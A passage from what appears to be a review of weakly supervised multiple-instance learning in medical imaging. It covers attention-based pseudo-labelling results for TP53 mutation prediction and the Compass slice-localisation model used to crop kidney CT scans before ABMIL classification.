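Pseudo-labels can also reinforce a mistake, because the most attended instance in a positive bag is always treated as positive. Chraki and colleagues tested WENO, another method that trains an instance classifier on attention scores. Its slide AUC for predicting TP53 gene mutations from lung cancer slides was 55.5, far below ABMIL's 74.0. They suggest that the visual signs of a mutation may be spread across the slide, so labelling individual patches as positive or negative adds noise.

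A separate model can also limit which slices can receive attention. Ariva and Fishman (2026), in *Weakly-supervised Kidney Tumor Classification from CT Scans*, trained a model called Compass to estimate how high in the body each slice lies, using the slice order and spacing already recorded in every scan. A radiologist marked the top and bottom slices of the kidneys in 20 scans, and Compass used these 40 marks to crop all the other scans to the same region.

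With only ten marked scans, cropping kept 95% of the tumour slices. It removed 58% to 68% of the average scan at the hospital where Ariva and Fishman developed it, depending on the number of marked scans, and it left at least one tumour slice in every scan that had any. They report that cropping was critical for ABMIL to work on scans from other sources. This fits the idea that, without cropping, ABMIL learns shortcuts from parts of the body unrelated to the kidneys. They evaluated only classification, so their results do not show whether attention found the tumours within the cropped region.

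Compass could also provide the anatomical baseline that Normal Guidance needs. A few dozen marked slices would be enough to locate an organ's level in every scan. Comparing a trained attention map with a fixed curve over that level would then show whether the map adds any information beyond anatomical position.
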